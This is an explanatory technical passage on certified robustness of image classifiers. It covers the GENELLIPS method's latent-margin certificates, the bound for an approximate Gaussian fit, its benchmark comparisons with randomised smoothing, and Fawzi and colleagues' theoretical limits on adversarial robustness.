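The certificate follows from how quickly the winning class can lose its lead m over the runner-up. When z moves by a distance r, the lead shrinks by at most 2cr + ar². Here c bounds the initial slope at z, and a bounds how much the curvature of the scores can speed up the loss. Setting this equal to m and solving for r gives the latent margin

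r = m / ( c + √(c² + a·m) ).

For two classes of equal size with identity covariance matrices, a is zero, c is the distance D between the centres, and m is d⁻² − d⁺². The formula then becomes (d⁻² − d⁺²)/2D, the distance to the plane between two prototypes. As before, dividing this latent margin by the encoder's local L gives a radius in pixels.

The full system, GENELLIPS, uses FARE-4, a version of the CLIP image encoder that other researchers fine-tuned on adversarial images. Emmanouilidis and colleagues kept FARE-4 frozen and trained extra layers on top to map its output to 128 coordinates. One part of the training loss moves the classes into nearly perpendicular subspaces, and another spreads each class evenly in all directions. For ImageNet, they added a third part that compares each class with random samples from a Gaussian distribution.

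### When the mixture is only approximate

Real latent representations never follow a Gaussian mixture exactly. Let P be their true distribution and Q the fitted mixture, and suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is at most ε. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that

certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(ε/2).

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the event that a latent representation receives a certificate. The probability of this event therefore differs by at most √(ε/2) between the two distributions.

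The loss is at most 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02 nats and at most 50 for 0.5 nats. In 128 dimensions, even a good fit can have a divergence above 0.5 nats. If the coordinates are independent and each contributes only 0.005 nats, the total is 0.64 nats and the bound on the loss rises to 57 points. Every class passed Mardia's test, a standard check for skewness and unusual tails, but the test does not give a value for ε.

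A poorly fitting mixture can make the classifier less accurate, but the certificate remains valid because the scores and the formula for r are the same wherever z came from. Counting the certified images in a test set therefore measures certified accuracy under the true distribution, with no deduction for poor fit. The theorem helps predict that accuracy from the fitted mixture.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, L, with CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image and extrapolates to the largest one. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large. Randomised smoothing does not carry this risk, so its certificates offer more assurance than those of GENELLIPS, even though the table below lists them together. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three L2 radii. SmoothAdv combines smoothing with adversarial training,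 and the last row is an ensemble of such networks.

| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENELLIPS | 90.14% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| SmoothAdv | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| SmoothAdv ensemble | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

GENELLIPS leads the ensemble by 18 points at a radius of 0.5, its largest lead, and by one point at a radius of 1.0. Both radii are below the 1.74 needed to cover the 8/255 budget.

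On ImageNet, GENELLIPS certified 45.7% of images at a radius of 1 and 31.1% at a radius of 2. DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise before classifying, certified 67.0% and 42.2%, but DensePure took 36.5 minutes per image and GENELLIPS took 2.7. Ordinary randomised smoothing, which does not require estimating L, took 3.0 minutes, so GENELLIPS was only slightly faster.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues ran PGD on synthetic Gaussian data, where the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack. Their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables include no results under attack. An adversarial example inside a claimed radius would show that the estimate of L was too low for that image. The tables also don't compare the Gaussian classes with another head on the same encoder, so how much the Gaussian classes contribute is unclear. FARE-4's adversarial training had probably already lowered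 L.

### An upper limit on robustness

How robust a classifier can be also depends on the data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates most of its probability in a small volume. Emmanouilidis and colleagues built on this line of work, using ellipsoids as the small volumes. An earlier theorem has a more pessimistic conclusion about data from a smooth generator.

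*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that every image is G(z), where z is a list of d standard normal numbers and G is a generator like the one in Defense-GAN. G stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Any image classifier then also divides the space of codes z into regions, one for each class.

Suppose two equally common classes have a flat boundary, so that the sign of the first number in z decides the class. About 95% of normal draws lie within 2 of zero, so about 95% of codes can change class by moving a distance of 2 or less, which moves the corresponding images by at most 2L. This holds for any d, but the typical length of a code is √d (10 when d = 100, and 100 when d = 10,000), so the change becomes tiny compared with the code as d grows.

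A cleverer classifier cannot escape this. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a flat boundary leaves fewer points near it than any other division into the same proportions. For any number of classes, none of which makes up more than half the data, the share of images that a change of length η can push into another class is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83%. With more classes of equal size the share grows, because there are more boundaries to be near.

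All these altered images come from the generator, so they look like ordinary data. An attacker who can make any change may succeed with a smaller one. But Fawzi and colleagues prove that against an ideal Defense-GAN, with a perfect search, this attacker still needs a change at least half as large as the one needed by an attacker who must stay within the generator's range.

To quantify the limit, they trained generators with 100-number codes. On CIFAR-10, the theorem predicts that at least a quarter of images change class under a perturbation no longer than 10% of a typical image's length. The measured perturbation length was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and 0.02% for the same kind of network trained normally. On SVHN, the limit was 36% and the measured length for a ResNet-101 was 1.4%.

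The adversarially trained network is therefore fifty times less robust than the CIFAR-10 limit allows. The limit is probably too high, because it relies on a conservative estimate of how much the generator stretches distances. The gap is only about 4.4-fold when measured on the codes, which requires no such estimate.

The theorem still applies if the generator only approximates the real images. The limit on the average distance to a misclassified image then rises by at most the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of generated and real images, which is roughly how far the generated images would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution.

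The assumption of a smooth generator matters more. Fawzi and colleagues observe that their theorem also applies to human vision. If people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional code. One exception is a generator that uses a separate function for each class, since it can leave gaps between classes.

Well-separated Gaussian classes leave such gaps. Suppose two classes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and their centres are 10 apart. The plane midway between them is 5 from each centre, and about 0.1% of points lie within 2 of the plane, compared with 95% when a boundary cuts a single Gaussian in half. Emmanouilidis and colleagues try to create this kind of distribution in latent space rather than in pixels.

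*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates from samples of real datasets how much of the data must lie near any boundary, and concludes that this concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) describes a large gap between the robustness limits implied by concentration and the robustness that adversarial training achieves. It argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels, which the earlier estimates ignored.
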